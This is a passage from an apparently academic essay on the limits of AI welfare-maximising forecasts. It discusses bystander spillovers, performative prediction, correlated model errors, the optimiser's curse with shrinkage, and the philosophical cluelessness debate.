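For each unit of benefit to the people served, bystanders lost about 1.3 units in France (48 jobs lost against 36 gained) and gained about 5 in Kenya. The programme with a benefit of 500 units to its 1,000 participants would have a net effect of about −170 units if its spillovers followed the French ratio, and about +3,100 if they followed the Kenyan one. Both ratios are rough, and the French one counts jobs while the Kenyan one counts spending. But the gap between them is much larger than any plausible error in forecasting the benefit to participants, so a system could forecast that benefit almost perfectly and still be wrong about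 whether the total effect is positive or negative.

### When people respond to the policy itself

An experiment in a few hundred areas leaves most of a country unchanged, but a system that advises or governs everybody does not. Suppose a system learns that onions earn farmers more than maize. If it advises 100 farmers to switch, they will probably profit. If it gives a million farmers the same advice, the extra onions will push down the price, even for farmers who never heard the advice.

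In 1976 the economist Robert Lucas made a general version of this point, now known as the Lucas critique. Patterns in past data reflect how people behaved under past policies, and people may behave differently once the policy changes. For example, records might show that unemployment falls when inflation rises. If a government then raises inflation deliberately, workers and firms may come to expect it and build it into wages and prices, so unemployment may not fall.

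When people act on a forecast, they can change the outcome it was meant to predict. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) calls such forecasts performative. In the paper's example, a bank charges a high interest rate to an applicant it considers risky, and the high rate makes the applicant more likely to default.

The usual response is to retrain the model on new data. Suppose that 10% of a group of borrowers would default if the bank predicted no risk at all, and that every percentage point of predicted risk adds half a point to the default rate:

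default rate = 10% + 0.5 × predicted rate

If the bank first predicts that 10% of borrowers will default, 15% do. It retrains and predicts 15%, but 17.5% default. The next forecasts are 17.5% and 18.75%, and they approach 20%, where the forecast matches the outcome and retraining changes nothing. Perdomo and colleagues call a model at that point performatively stable.

The stable forecast is perfectly accurate, yet the bank's own reaction to it causes half of the defaults. A system's forecasts can therefore be accurate and still do harm. Perdomo and colleagues distinguish a stable model from an optimal one, which has the smallest error once people have responded to it, but both standards concern prediction error. A system that maximises total welfare has to compare how well people would fare under each forecast it could act on.

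Retraining doesn't always settle. If everyone avoids a clinic on days it is forecast to be crowded and goes on days it is forecast to be quiet, each forecast learned from the previous day is wrong, and the clinic alternates between full and empty. Perdomo and colleagues give an abstract example with the same pattern. They prove that retraining settles if small changes in the model cause only small changes in the data and the measure of error meets certain mathematical conditions. In the bank example, the forecasts settle because an extra point of predicted risk adds less than a point of defaults. A survey of the field, also titled *Performative Prediction* (2023), describes similar results for many variants, including several systems retraining at once.

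*Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (Hardt, 2026) shows that retraining a model can settle even when people respond strongly to its forecasts. Part of the outcome must be independent of the model, like the 10% in the bank example, and the training must penalise large forecasts. If everyone responds equally strongly, the forecasts end up proportional to the independent part, so they rank cases correctly, but the penalty makes them too small. With a penalty half as heavy as the error term, outcomes settle at 1.5 times the forecasts. If some groups respond more strongly than others, the ranking can also be wrong, which is likely to matter for people who differ from those in the data.

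Hardt also gives a way to measure the response. The bank's forecasts rose from 10% to 15% and then to 17.5%, so the second rise was half the first. Each point of predicted risk therefore adds half a point of defaults, and the bank can calculate the stable forecast of 20% without further rounds. This calculation works only if the response stays the same from one round to the next.

These mathematical results apply to real people only to the extent that their assumptions hold. When Perdomo and colleagues tested retraining on credit scoring, they used real borrowers' records but assumed how applicants would react. Retraining also requires observed outcomes, which a system does not have for unseen people or for a policy nobody has tried.

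### Simulated economies

A system could instead try a policy on simulated people who respond to it. *The AI Economist* (2020) introduced a well-known early attempt, which Zheng, Trott and colleagues developed further in *The AI Economist* (2021). Simulated workers learn by trial and reward how to earn a living, while a simulated planner learns which taxes produce the best result for society. Neither starts with any knowledge of economics. Higher taxes can make incomes more equal but discourage work, and the planner learns this from how the workers react.

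Training is unstable because the workers and the planner each keep changing what the other has to learn. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), the researchers let the workers adapt to random taxes before the planner started learning, so the workers already knew how to respond to many of the tax systems it could choose. This addresses Lucas's objection in principle, because the simulation predicts how workers will behave under each policy instead of assuming that their old behaviour will continue.

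In a simple economy with a known solution, Zheng and colleagues found that the planner learned the tax policy that economic theory recommends. In more complex simulated economies, its taxes produced higher total welfare than the other policies they tried. Neither test compared the forecasts with figures from a real economy.

The simulated workers can also respond only in ways the researchers allowed. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* notes that the ranking of tax policies depends on there being no other responses, and on how the planner defines social welfare. If real people could also hide income or move abroad, a tax that looked best in the simulation might raise much less money. A follow-up paper, *Building a Foundation for Data-Driven, Interpretable, and Robust Policy Design* (2021), calls the work a proof of concept and does not endorse using its learned policies in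 practice.

The Kenyan experiment allows a rare comparison between a simulated economy and a measured total effect. Egger and colleagues estimate that each dollar transferred raised local output by about $2.50. An earlier simulation, built from economic equations, had predicted between $1.60 and $1.90 for cash transfers in rural Kenya. It correctly predicted an increase, but only about two thirds to three quarters of its size. A simple textbook formula, using the share of extra income that the households in the study spent on local production, gives about $3.20, which is too high. Errors of this size would not have changed the decision to give the cash, though they could change which of two good programmes a system prefers. The simulation was not a machine-learning system, and one success with cash transfers is weak evidence that the effects of job counselling can be predicted as well.

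Societies of language-model agents, which researchers have been developing in 2025 and 2026, could respond in ways that no programmer has listed. Each agent has a profile and decides in words what to buy, where to work or what to tell others, so it might, for example, hide income. But such a society would have the same faults as simulated respondents, who vary too little and whose actions follow their attitudes too closely. Interaction between agents could make these faults worse. If 30% of real farmers would follow advice to plant onions but 60% of the agents do, the simulated harvest will be far too large, and so will the forecast fall in price for every other farmer.

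Agents can hold lifelike conversations and still produce wrong totals. A good test would give the agents a description of a programme and ask what happens to the people the programme leaves out. Because a language model may have been trained on the French and Kenyan results, the test would need new experiments that randomise whole areas.

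## Adding up forecasts over many people

A system can be wrong about nearly every one of a million people and still forecast their total welfare well, because its overestimates for some people offset its underestimates for others. This works only if the errors are independent, meaning that an overestimate for one person makes an overestimate for the next no more or less likely. An error shared by everyone does not cancel. For example, a system might assume that a programme doesn't affect bystanders when it actually lowers each bystander's welfare by 0.001 SD.

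### How errors grow with the number of people

Suppose the forecast for person *i* is wrong by *b* + *eᵢ*. Here *b* is the shared error and *eᵢ* is an independent error that averages zero and has a standard deviation of *s*. Over *N* people,

total error = *b* × *N* + ( *e₁* + *e₂* + … + *e_N* )

The variance of an error is the square of its standard deviation. Variances of independent errors add, so the sum in brackets has a variance of *N* × *s*² and a typical size of *s* × √*N*. With four times as many people, the total of the independent errors typically doubles, while the total from the shared error quadruples.

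The table uses an independent error of 0.1 SD per person and a shared error of 0.001 SD.

| People | Independent errors (units) | Shared error (units) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 0.1 |
| 10,000 | 10 | 10 |
| 1,000,000 | 100 | 1,000 |
| 100,000,000 | 1,000 | 100,000 |

For the million bystanders of the job programme, the independent errors typically shift the total by 100 units, a fifth of the participants' 500-unit gain. The shared error is a hundred times smaller for each person, but it shifts the total by 1,000 units, twice the participants' gain, because it does not cancel out across people as independent errors largely do. The two shifts are equal at (*s* ÷ *b*)² people, which here is 10,000.

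Even a tiny correlation between the errors in forecasts for different people has almost the same effect as a shared error. If each error has a standard deviation of 0.1 SD and any two errors have a correlation of 0.0001, the typical error in the total for a million people is about 1,000 SD, compared with 100 SD if the errors were independent. Checking the forecasts for 300 people would not reveal this, because the correlation typically shifts the average error by only about 0.001 SD, while chance alone would shift it by about 0.006 SD in a sample that size.

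Many errors fall between independent across people and shared by everyone, because people in the same place share them. Suppose the million people live in 1,000 villages of equal size, and the forecast for each village is off by about 0.01 SD for everyone in it. If the villages' errors are independent, the total is typically off by about 316 units. If every village has the same error, the total is off by about 10,000 units.

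### Why learned systems make shared errors

A learned system applies the same lessons from one body of data to everyone, so a mistake in those lessons affects everyone. The models Wang tested seem to have made one prediction per country, and an error in that prediction would apply to the whole population. A forecast that leaves out a general rise in rents is wrong in the same direction for every tenant. Bickley notes that GPT-4's estimates of treatment effects were about twice the real size, so they would overstate the benefit to a whole group.

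Repeating a question to one model removes little of this error, and asking different models helps less than it would if their errors were independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. On a second set of answers, from 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%.

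Kim and colleagues found that models from the same developer or with the same architecture made more similar mistakes. More accurate models also made more similar mistakes, even after the researchers accounted for developer and architecture. Consulting several models may therefore become a weaker safeguard as models improve. Shared mistakes also make models less reliable at checking each other. When Kim and colleagues had a model mark other models' answers, it overrated models less accurate than itself because it accepted wrong answers that it would also have given.

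*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) shows how shared errors weaken a majority vote. On average, 87% of the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one model was right on 98.4%. These tests used questions with fixed answers, and some questions included a tempting wrong option, so the tests do not measure how strongly errors in forecasts of treatment effects are correlated. If that correlation were 0.6, averaging 15 equally good models would reduce the typical error by only 21%, and averaging more models could reduce it by at most 23%.

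Human forecasters also make errors in common. *Simple models predict behavior at least as well as behavioral scientists* (2022) found that behavioural scientists systematically overestimated how well interventions work. Averaging their forecasts would remove much of the random error but not this shared overestimation.

Models can also share errors when they measure results. *Benchmark Illusion* (2026) reanalysed an experiment in which a literacy programme improved pupils' argumentative writing by an effect size of 0.44, by human marking. When eight language models marked the essays instead, the estimated effects ranged from 0.19 to 0.35. All eight were below the human estimate, so no average of them could reach it. Even the model whose marks correlated best with the human ones, at 0.73, gave a fairly low estimate. A model can agree well with human markers overall and still mark essays from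 the treated group too low. A system that learned from such marks would undervalue the programme for every pupil.

Li and Ji found that errors in average effects could grow even as predictions of individuals' answers became more accurate, so better individual predictions don't prove that a shared error has shrunk. The direct way to find a shared error is to compare forecast averages with experiments. Chetty, Fogel and colleagues (2026) did this for American workforce training in *Experimentally Validated Digital Twins*. They used tax records to predict what participants would have earned without the training, compared these predictions with actual earnings to estimate its effect, and checked the estimates against 37 randomised trials. This let them estimate how the bias varied from trial to trial, as well as test whether there was any. The estimates' typical error was about as large as that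 of the trials, and 60% smaller than that of older statistical methods.

Suppose such a comparison showed that forecasts were too high by 0.03 SD on average, and that the error varied around this average by 0.05 SD from programme to programme. A system could subtract the 0.03, but the 1,000 participants in any one programme would still share an error of about 0.05 SD, or 50 units in total. Over 100 programmes with independent errors, the total error would be only about 500 units, compared with perhaps 50,000 units produced by the programmes. The errors average out this way only if the system does not select programmes for their high forecasts.

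### The optimiser's curse

*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) showed that the option with the highest forecast usually turns out worse than forecast, even if the forecasts were correct on average before anyone chose between them. This is because the highest forecast is likely to be one that happened to be too high. *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) gives the example of a student's best grade from several exams, which tends to overstate the student's usual performance.

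The figures in the table apply when all the options have the same true value and their forecasts have independent, bell-shaped errors of equal size. Smith and Winkler give the figures for up to ten options, and the rest come from the same calculation.

| Number of options | Average overestimate of the winner (in error standard deviations) |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 |
| 3 | 0.85 |
| 10 | 1.54 |
| 100 | 2.51 |
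| 1,000 | 3.24 |

To prove this in general, call the chosen option A and the option that is actually best B. A's forecast is at least as high as B's, or the system would not have chosen A, and A's true value is no higher than B's. The error in A's forecast (forecast minus true value) is therefore at least as large as the error in B's. Since B's forecast is correct on average, A's must be correct or too high on average.

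Suppose a system compares ten versions of the job programme, each truly worth 500 units to its participants, and the forecast for each version has a typical error of 100 units. The highest forecast will be about 654 units on average, or about 751 with 100 versions. The statistician Andrew Gelman stresses in *The optimizer's curse* (2026) that the curse is this over-optimism, not a bad choice. In this example, the system loses nothing by choosing the version with the highest forecast, because all the versions are equally good.

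When the alternative is to do nothing, which has a known value of zero, a system can choose a harmful version of a programme because its forecast is too high. Suppose every version has a true net effect of −1,000 units, including effects on bystanders, and the forecasts have independent errors of about 1,000 units. If the system considers one version, the forecast would be positive about 16% of the time. If it considers ten, at least one forecast would be positive 82% of the time, and the system would run a harmful programme. Considering more versions makes this mistake more likely, unless the search also finds options that are truly better.

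The optimiser's curse is weaker when the options' true values are further apart. Smith and Winkler (2007), correcting an error in their original simulation, give figures for three options with evenly spaced true values. When neighbouring options are one standard deviation of forecast error apart, the forecast for the chosen option is too high by 0.54 standard deviations on average (first reported as 0.22), and the system picks the best option 73% of the time. When they are two standard deviations apart, the forecast is too high by 0.21 standard deviations on average, and the system picks the best option 92% of the time.

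The curse is also weaker when the options share errors, because a shared error raises or lowers every forecast together and doesn't change which option looks best. If the errors of different options have a correlation of 0.75, the overestimate in the table falls by half. Smith and Winkler give the example of several plans for developing an oil field that all rely on the same estimate of how much oil the field holds.

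Choosing the option with the better forecast can also turn independent errors into a shared upward bias. Gelman describes a decision maker who chooses this way between two options in each of many situations and then adds up the expected results. Suppose a system does this in 1,000 districts, where the two options are equally good and each forecast has a typical error of 100 units. If the system chose at random, the total would typically be off by about 3,200 units in either direction. Because it picks the higher forecast each time, the forecasts it adds up are too high by 56 units on average, and the total is too high by about 56,000.

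The same bias affects systems that tune a decision rule to data. *Optimizer's Information Criterion* (2023) shows that if a system picks the rule that performs best on its data, that performance overestimates how well the rule will do on new cases. The paper relates this to overfitting, in which a model learns chance patterns in its training data. In *SAGE* (2026), an AI agent repeatedly tested changes to prompts and kept the best, for an apparent combined gain of 29.4%. The paper treats that figure as too high because the agent chose the best changes using noisy measurements.

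### Correcting the winner's forecast

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to combine each forecast with a prior, which is what the system would expect of such an option before seeing its forecast. In the simplest case, this means moving each forecast part of the way towards the prior mean:

adjusted forecast = prior mean + *w* × ( forecast − prior mean )

*w* = *t*² ÷ ( *t*² + *s*² )

Here *t* is the standard deviation of the options' true values and *s* is the standard deviation of the forecast's error. Statisticians call this adjustment shrinkage. If the error is small compared with the real differences between options, *w* is close to 1 and the forecast barely changes. If the options all have the same true value, *w* is 0 and every forecast becomes the prior mean.

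Suppose programmes of a certain type raise participants' welfare by 0.1 SD on average, and their true effects vary around that average with a standard deviation of 0.1 SD. One such programme has been trialled, while another is a new idea with a much less certain forecast.

| Programme | Forecast (SD) | Typical error, *s* (SD) | Weight, *w* | Adjusted forecast (SD) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tried | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.8 | 0.26 |
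| New | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.2 | 0.18 |

Shrinking the forecasts to account for their uncertainty lowers the new programme's expected gain for 1,000 participants from 500 units to 180, but the tried programme's only from 300 to 260, so the tried programme now ranks higher. If both forecasts had been equally uncertain, shrinkage would have lowered them without changing their order.

Lowering the forecasts can still matter when a system weighs participants' gains against bystanders' losses. *Valuing Winners* (2026) finds that the best correction depends on whether the goal is to pick the best option or to estimate the chosen option's value.

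Past experiments can supply the prior. Mudd, Zaidi and colleagues estimated priors from data and adjusted the amount of shrinkage to each experiment in *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (2026). In simulations and real tests at Meta, their method reduced bias more than existing methods and gave more reliable uncertainty ranges.

DellaVigna and Vivalt apply shrinkage to human forecasts and use the corrected forecasts to design experiments with more statistical power (a better chance of detecting a real effect). The size of the forecast matters because researchers who expect twice the true effect will enrol only about a quarter of the people they need.

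Some forecasts need little shrinking because they already account for uncertainty. Vivalt asked language models for a mean prediction that took uncertainty into account. The slope of 0.86 for GPT-6 Astra suggests that its forecasts should be moved about 14% of the way towards their average. A system that applied the formula as if those forecasts were raw measurements would shrink them twice. But the slope comes from treatments that researchers chose to test, and it could be much lower among thousands of options that a system generated and ranked itself.

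### Wrong priors and errors common to every option

Shrinkage works well only if the prior is accurate. Suppose the two programmes are for herders, and programmes of this type lower herders' welfare by 0.1 SD on average instead of raising it. With the correct prior, the adjusted forecast falls from 0.26 to 0.22 SD for the tried programme, but from 0.18 to 0.02 SD for the new one. A wrong prior matters more when the forecast itself is less informative. Mudd, Friedberg and colleagues (2025), in an earlier version of their paper, warn that this sensitivity to the prior may be especially serious after selection. In the comments on *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*, an online explanation of the remedy, one reader asked which prior to use and another worried that the correction might hide old mistakes.

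A suitable prior for unseen people is hard to find. Vivalt's sample contains relatively few unfavourable effects, so a prior based on it would be optimistic. It would also mainly describe effects on the people researchers meant to affect. A prior for bystanders would have to come from experiments that measured spillovers, and few experiments have done so.

Shrinkage also cannot remove an error that all the options share. Suppose three programmes have forecasts of 500, 400 and 300 units, and each forecast omits a loss of 1,000 units from higher rents. The true values are −500, −600 and −700. The forecasts rank the programmes correctly, but doing nothing would be better than any of them. If the prior mean comes from earlier forecasts with the same omission, shrinking towards it does not correct the error.

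### When small effects on unseen people can drop out

A defender of welfare maximisation can reply that this adjustment makes the problem of unseen people easier. If a system has no idea whether a programme helps or harms unseen people, its prior for the effect on them should centre on zero. Its forecast of that effect is mostly noise, so *w* is close to 0 and so is the adjusted forecast. The system can then rank programmes by what they do for participants.

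The reply is sound if the system's evidence does not favour one option over another, even when the possible effects are large. If the total effect on bystanders is equally likely to be +1,000 or −1,000 units, its expected value is zero, and a programme that gives its participants 500 units is still better in expectation than doing nothing. Philosophers disagree about whether remote effects are balanced in this way.

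The reply can fail even when zero is the most likely effect, because an unlikely harm can still make the expected effect negative. It also fails if the system knows of a reason to expect harm, such as competition for a fixed number of jobs, or a reason to expect benefit, such as outside money reaching businesses that can serve more customers.

Some programmes help their participants partly at other people's expense, which may be why their measured benefits are so large. A system that picks the programmes with the largest benefits to participants would then pick a disproportionate number of these. Even if the average programme has no effect on bystanders, zero would be the wrong prior for the programmes the system selects.

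An effect that doesn't change how a system ranks its options can still be worth investigating. Suppose the total effect on bystanders follows a bell curve centred on zero with a standard deviation of 1,000 units. A system that runs the programme immediately can expect a net gain of 500 units. If it could first learn the true effect and cancel the programme whenever the net result would be negative, it could expect about 700. Learning the true effect would therefore be worth up to about 200 units.

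A prior centred on zero must also be accurate to within a fraction of a thousandth of an SD. Suppose programmes of this kind harm each bystander by the break-even 0.0005 SD on average. Across 100 programmes with a million bystanders each, a system that assumes no effect on bystanders will overestimate the total benefit by 50,000 units. This equals the total gain to participants.

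## Effects that nobody can foresee

A system can safely leave remote effects out of the ranking only if it has no more reason to expect harm from them than benefit. In his 2000 paper "Consequentialism and Cluelessness", which started the current debate, the philosopher James Lenman argued that such effects are far larger than those an agent can foresee, and that nobody has any idea whether they are good or bad. Consequentialism is the view that an act's consequences determine whether it is right, and utilitarianism is one version of it.

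### Lenman's argument

Lenman imagines a bandit in what is now southern Germany, a century before the birth of Jesus. The bandit raids a village and, on a whim, spares a pregnant woman. She turns out to be an ancestor of Adolf Hitler, so an act of mercy has led to millions of deaths. The argument behind the story has five steps:

1. Many ordinary acts change which children people conceive, because a delay of a few seconds can mean that a different sperm fertilises the egg.
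2. Each new person affects the lives of others and has children of their own, so the differences keep multiplying.
3. The resulting differences in history are far larger than the effects the agent could foresee, and nobody can tell whether they are good or bad.
4. According to consequentialism, the right act is the one with the best actual consequences.
5. If consequentialism is true, people can therefore almost never tell which act is right, and the theory cannot guide them.

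The biology in the first two steps is hard to dispute. *Cluelessness* (Greaves, 2016) describes someone who stops to help an old lady across the road. This changes the timing of the rest of both their journeys, so they slightly delay or hurry other people, some of whom will conceive a child that day. *Chance and the dissipation of our acts' effects* (Shiller) sets out Lenman's reasoning that the number of changed people at least doubles with each generation. At that rate, one changed person becomes more than a thousand after ten generations.

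Teaching notes on the paper, MIT OpenCourseWare's *Notes on Lenman, "Consequentialism and Cluelessness"* (2009), extend the argument. Starting the Holocaust also changed who would later exist, so a consequentialist would have to say that nobody can tell whether Hitler acted wrongly. He obviously did, so on this argument consequentialism must be false. One reply in the notes is to count only the effects an act causes in the everyday sense, which excludes effects that come about through other people's free choices. But that would be a strange rule for a system that maximises total welfare, which would then ignore a rise in rents because landlords chose to raise them.

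Changing who exists also complicates the sum of welfare. If a person exists only when the system takes action *a*, they have no welfare under the default to subtract from their welfare under *a*. A system that adds up everyone's welfare usually counts the missing value as zero, so an extra happy life is a gain. Many philosophers reject this, and no forecast can settle the disagreement.

### Do the effects fade or cancel out?

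Earlier consequentialists had assumed that an act's effects fade. G. E. Moore tentatively suggested in 1903 that later events depend more and more on circumstances that are the same whichever act we choose, until only trivial differences remain. J. J. C. Smart wrote more confidently in 1973 that remote consequences shrink towards zero "like the furthermost ripples on a pond". Neither explains why the number of changed lives should stop growing. Shiller suggests that Moore, who wrote before modern genetics, may not have grasped how such changes multiply.

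Greaves uses the theory of random walks to argue that good and bad surprises can't be expected to roughly balance. When many independent steps go up or down by chance, they partly cancel, but the size of their total still tends to grow with the square root of their number. Independent forecasting errors add up in the same way. Suppose a job programme gives its participants 500 units of welfare and also changes a million later lives, each by one unit up or down at random. The later effects typically total about 1,000 units in either direction, and they make the programme a net loss about 31% of the time. With 100 million changed lives, they do so about 48% of the time. Greaves concedes to Lenman that nobody can be much more than 50% confident that an act's actual consequences will be better than those of the alternative.

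Shiller defends a version of the fading view by assuming that some events are truly random. Placing the three of diamonds on top of a deck before a fair shuffle does not change the probability of drawing it afterwards. Chance events between the bandit's time and the twentieth century may similarly have changed history so much that some dictator like Hitler was about as likely to emerge whatever the bandit did.

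He also imagines two coins, one landing heads 98% of the time and the other tails 98% of the time. Someone starts with one of them. After each toss, they keep the coin if it landed the way it is biased and switch to the other if it didn't. The hundredth toss has only about a 50.8% chance of matching the first coin's bias. The choice of starting coin has almost no effect by then, even though each toss depends heavily on the one before.

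Shiller's argument is a good reason to expect that most everyday acts barely change the odds of war or democracy centuries from now. It is less useful to a system that multiplies probabilities by numbers of people. Shiller allows for a future population of a few quintillion. If there were one quintillion (10¹⁸) future people and an outcome lowered each person's welfare by one unit, an act that raised the probability of that outcome by 10⁻²⁰ would reduce expected total welfare by 0.01 units. An act that raised it by 10⁻¹⁰ would reduce expected total welfare by 100 million units. Shiller's argument shows that the shift in probability is small, but not which of these two sizes it is closer to.

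Genuine chance is also a problem for the idea that the right act is the one with the best actual consequences. If the bandit had killed the woman, perhaps no particular history *would* have followed, only a range of histories that *might* have. In *Consequentialism, Cluelessness, Clumsiness, and Counterfactuals*, Hájek objects that the usual definition of a right act makes no sense on one reading, and on another relies on a startling assumption about what would have happened.

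### Cancelling in expectation

Ranking actions by expected value does not require knowing their actual consequences. In an example from the philosopher Frank Jackson (1991), a doctor has three drugs for a patient with a minor complaint. The first will partly relieve it. One of the other two will cure the patient completely and the other will kill him, but the doctor cannot tell which is which. She should give the first drug, even though she knows it is not the best of the three.

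Shelly Kagan used expected value to answer the worry about unforeseeable effects in 1998. An act has some tiny chance of leading to an unforeseen disaster, but it has an equal chance of leading to something unforeseen and wonderful, so neither possibility is a reason for or against it. Greaves develops this reply by comparing acts in pairs. Helping the old lady might somehow lead to an extra murderous dictator in the twenty-second century. For every story in which it does, an equally plausible story has the dictator appear because nobody helped her. If *p* is the probability that helping produces the dictator, *q* is the probability that not helping does, and *V* is the harm the dictator does, then

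effect on the comparison = ( *q* − *p* ) × *V*

This is zero when *p* and *q* are equal, however large *V* is. Greaves calls such cases simple cluelessness and concludes that we can still act on expected consequences in them.

Lenman had already objected that this reasoning relies on a principle of indifference, under which possibilities get equal probabilities when there is no more evidence for one than for another. In its general form the principle contradicts itself. Suppose someone is about to draw a book from an unfamiliar shelf. If the possibilities are "red" and "not red", red gets a probability of one half, but if they are red, blue, green and yellow, it gets one quarter. Greaves replies that this refutes only the unrestricted principle. Everyone gives heads and tails equal probabilities for an unfamiliar coin, and she argues that medical statistics also needs similar starting assumptions.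 She admits that nobody has stated the correct restricted version, but thinks it clearly applies to the paired stories about the old lady. That seems right, because the two stories differ only in which act comes first, whereas the book's possible colours can be divided up in many ways.

The reply requires a machine to treat *p* and *q* as exactly equal. A person can judge them equal, but a learned system that estimates each separately will almost never get two identical numbers. A difference of one in a billion, multiplied by a stake of a trillion units, comes to 1,000 units. That is twice the job programme's benefit to its participants, and all of it would be noise. The designers would have to build the symmetry in, for example by having the system estimate only differences that it has some specific reason to expect.

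Lenman also thought that a foreseeable benefit becomes a very weak reason for acting once it is tiny compared with the act's unknown effects. Chappell (2023), in *The Cluelessness Objection*, answers that the strength of the reason depends on the size of the benefit, not on the size of the unknown effects, so saving a life is worth as much when a billion other lives are at stake as when none are. Lenman also objects that having no idea whether an act will be wonderful or terrible is different from knowing that it makes no difference. Chappell agrees, but thinks this should affect how anxious we feel and how much we want further information, and need not change our choice.

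Chappell also denies that a moral theory has to be usable. If you must push a lever left or right to save the world and have no clue which way works, the fate of the world still matters, and you are unlucky. This may well defend utilitarianism as an account of what matters, but it would not help someone building a machine to act on it.

### Large stakes and repeated choices

Some foreseeable stakes are so large that doubt about the far future seems not to matter. Cowen (2006), in *The Epistemic Problem Does Not Refute Consequentialism*, imagines a suicide bomber with a nuclear device in Manhattan. Stopping the bomber will change who is born later and might bring about a future Hitler, yet nobody would conclude that there is no reason to stop him. Cowen adds that the world might end soon anyway, perhaps because of an asteroid, and then there would be only near effects. If later effects are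 truly incalculable, the choice should be based on that short future. This second argument is weaker than the first because it assumes that incalculable effects can be left out of the comparison, which is the point in dispute.

Cowen is less sure about small stakes. In an example of Lenman's, Allied commanders must choose between two beaches for the D-Day landings. The choice may decide the war, but they have no military reason to prefer either beach, and landing at one of them will break a dog's leg. Lenman finds it hard to believe that the dog should settle the question. Cowen explains this intuition with what he calls the Principle of Roughness. If we judge Mozart and Beethoven to be roughly equal, discovering one more short piano piece by Beethoven does not make him the better composer, though discovering fifty new symphonies as good as his Fifth might. Similarly, the choice of beach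 is clear again if landing at one would kill a hundred civilians instead of hurting a dog.

Cowen therefore recommends giving extra weight to big events, such as stopping a nuclear attack or curing smallpox, and less to small ones, such as making American families $20 richer. A system that maximises total welfare can't easily follow this advice, because for it a broken leg is enough to settle an exact tie, and a loss of 0.0005 SD to each of a million bystanders is as large as the total benefit of the job programme. Cowen grants that many small benefits can add up to a big one, but thinks some values may outweigh any number of lesser ones. Someone would have to tell the system which values those are, and it would no longer be maximising a simple sum.

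Cowen's most useful point for forecasting is that complete ignorance is rare. If commanders choosing between two beaches know only that one would be better in a very unlikely windstorm, that is enough to decide between them. If two remedies for a million children with smallpox might each cure anywhere from none to all of them, doctors should still use the one that looks slightly better. Acting on such a slight advantage means being wrong most of the time, and Cowen compares political judgement to betting on a roulette wheel that favours one number a little. He concludes that people should be firm about their goals but tentative about their methods. A machine that acted on such thin evidence would also be wrong most of the time, so it would need to stay easy to correct.

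A slight advantage becomes more reliable when an agent acts on it repeatedly. Burch-Brown (2014), in *Clues for Consequentialists*, uses statistical theory to argue that certain patterns of action tend to have better consequences, which gives us reason to follow strategies based on them. Over many programmes, independent random effects, like independent forecasting errors, add up more slowly than a steady foreseeable gain, so the gain eventually dominates. But a hidden harm common to every programme would add up just as steadily as the gain. Researchers can learn how a type of action tends to turn out only over the periods their records cover, and such a harm may appear later.

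### Reasons on both sides

Greaves thinks cluelessness is a real threat when there are conflicting grounds for expecting an act to have systematic remote effects. She calls this complex cluelessness. It arises when there is some reason to think that the unforeseen consequences of one act will tend to be substantially better than those of another, there is also some reason to think the reverse, and it is unclear how to weigh these reasons.

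Her main example is giving to the Against Malaria Foundation, a charity that distributes insecticide-treated bednets. When she wrote, the standard estimate of its effectiveness counted only the deaths it prevented among children under five. But a child who survives adds one person to the population for perhaps sixty years and may have children. Lower child mortality also changes how many children other parents decide to have, in ways that are hard to estimate. If the net result is a larger population, the effects on everybody else could easily exceed the benefit to the child. There are serious arguments both that the world has too many people and that it has too few.

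Political effects are also disputed. Greaves cites Emily Clough's worry that when outsiders pay for health services, governments may do less to provide them and citizens may stop demanding them from the government. The harm from worse public services might or might not outweigh the direct benefit to health.

The case that the world is overpopulated might rest on pressure on land and water, and the case that it is underpopulated on the ideas and labour that extra people contribute. Because these arguments are not mirror images, we cannot pair them up and assume they cancel out. Greaves sees no reason to give each side a probability of exactly one half just because the arguments conflict.

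Chappell replies that reasons nobody can assess cannot guide anyone, so the known benefit of saving a child should stand until someone shows how to revise it. This is a sensible rule for someone giving a few hundred dollars, who he suggests can often ignore the problem. But he treats reasons that nobody has weighed as if they were absent. A ministry with two well-argued reports, one predicting great harm from a policy and the other great benefit, has different evidence from a ministry with neither. Chappell also thinks that further investigation is more worthwhile for a funder directing billions, and a system making decisions for millions of people is in the funder's position.

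*The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* (2019) argues that Greaves's distinction between simple and complex cases fails, and that cluelessness is a worse problem than she believes. Even trivial acts seem to have small systematic effects. Someone who takes the bus instead of driving delays strangers at random, which favours neither choice, but also slightly reduces pollution and slightly increases the bus company's income. Over a long enough future, neither of these last two effects is obviously too small to matter.

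### When one probability is not enough

One response to complex cluelessness is to use a range of probabilities instead of a single one. Suppose the job programme's 500-unit benefit to participants comes with a long-run effect on population that will turn out to be worth either +2,000 or −2,000 units. If *p* is the probability that it is good, the programme's expected total is

500 + 2,000*p* − 2,000(1 − *p*) = 4,000*p* − 1,500

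which is positive when *p* is above 0.375. If the evidence rules out only values below 0.2 and above 0.7, the expected total could be anywhere from −700 to +1,300. Philosophers call such a range imprecise probabilities, or imprecise credences, because it describes an agent who has good reason not to settle on one number.

The agent still has to choose, and Greaves compares three rules for doing so.

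| Rule | Test | Verdict on the programme and on doing nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Liberal | An act is permissible unless some alternative is better under every probability in the range | Both are permissible |
| Restrictive | An act is permissible only if no alternative is better under any probability in the range | Neither is permissible |
| Supervaluational | Each probability gives its own verdict, and where they disagree there is no settled fact | It is indeterminate which is permissible |

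None of them recommends the programme over doing nothing, and a modest improvement would not change this. Raising the participants' benefit from 500 to 600 units moves the range to between −600 and +1,400, which still includes zero. The same thing happened with Beethoven's extra piano piece. In an ordinary tie, by contrast, any improvement would decide the matter.

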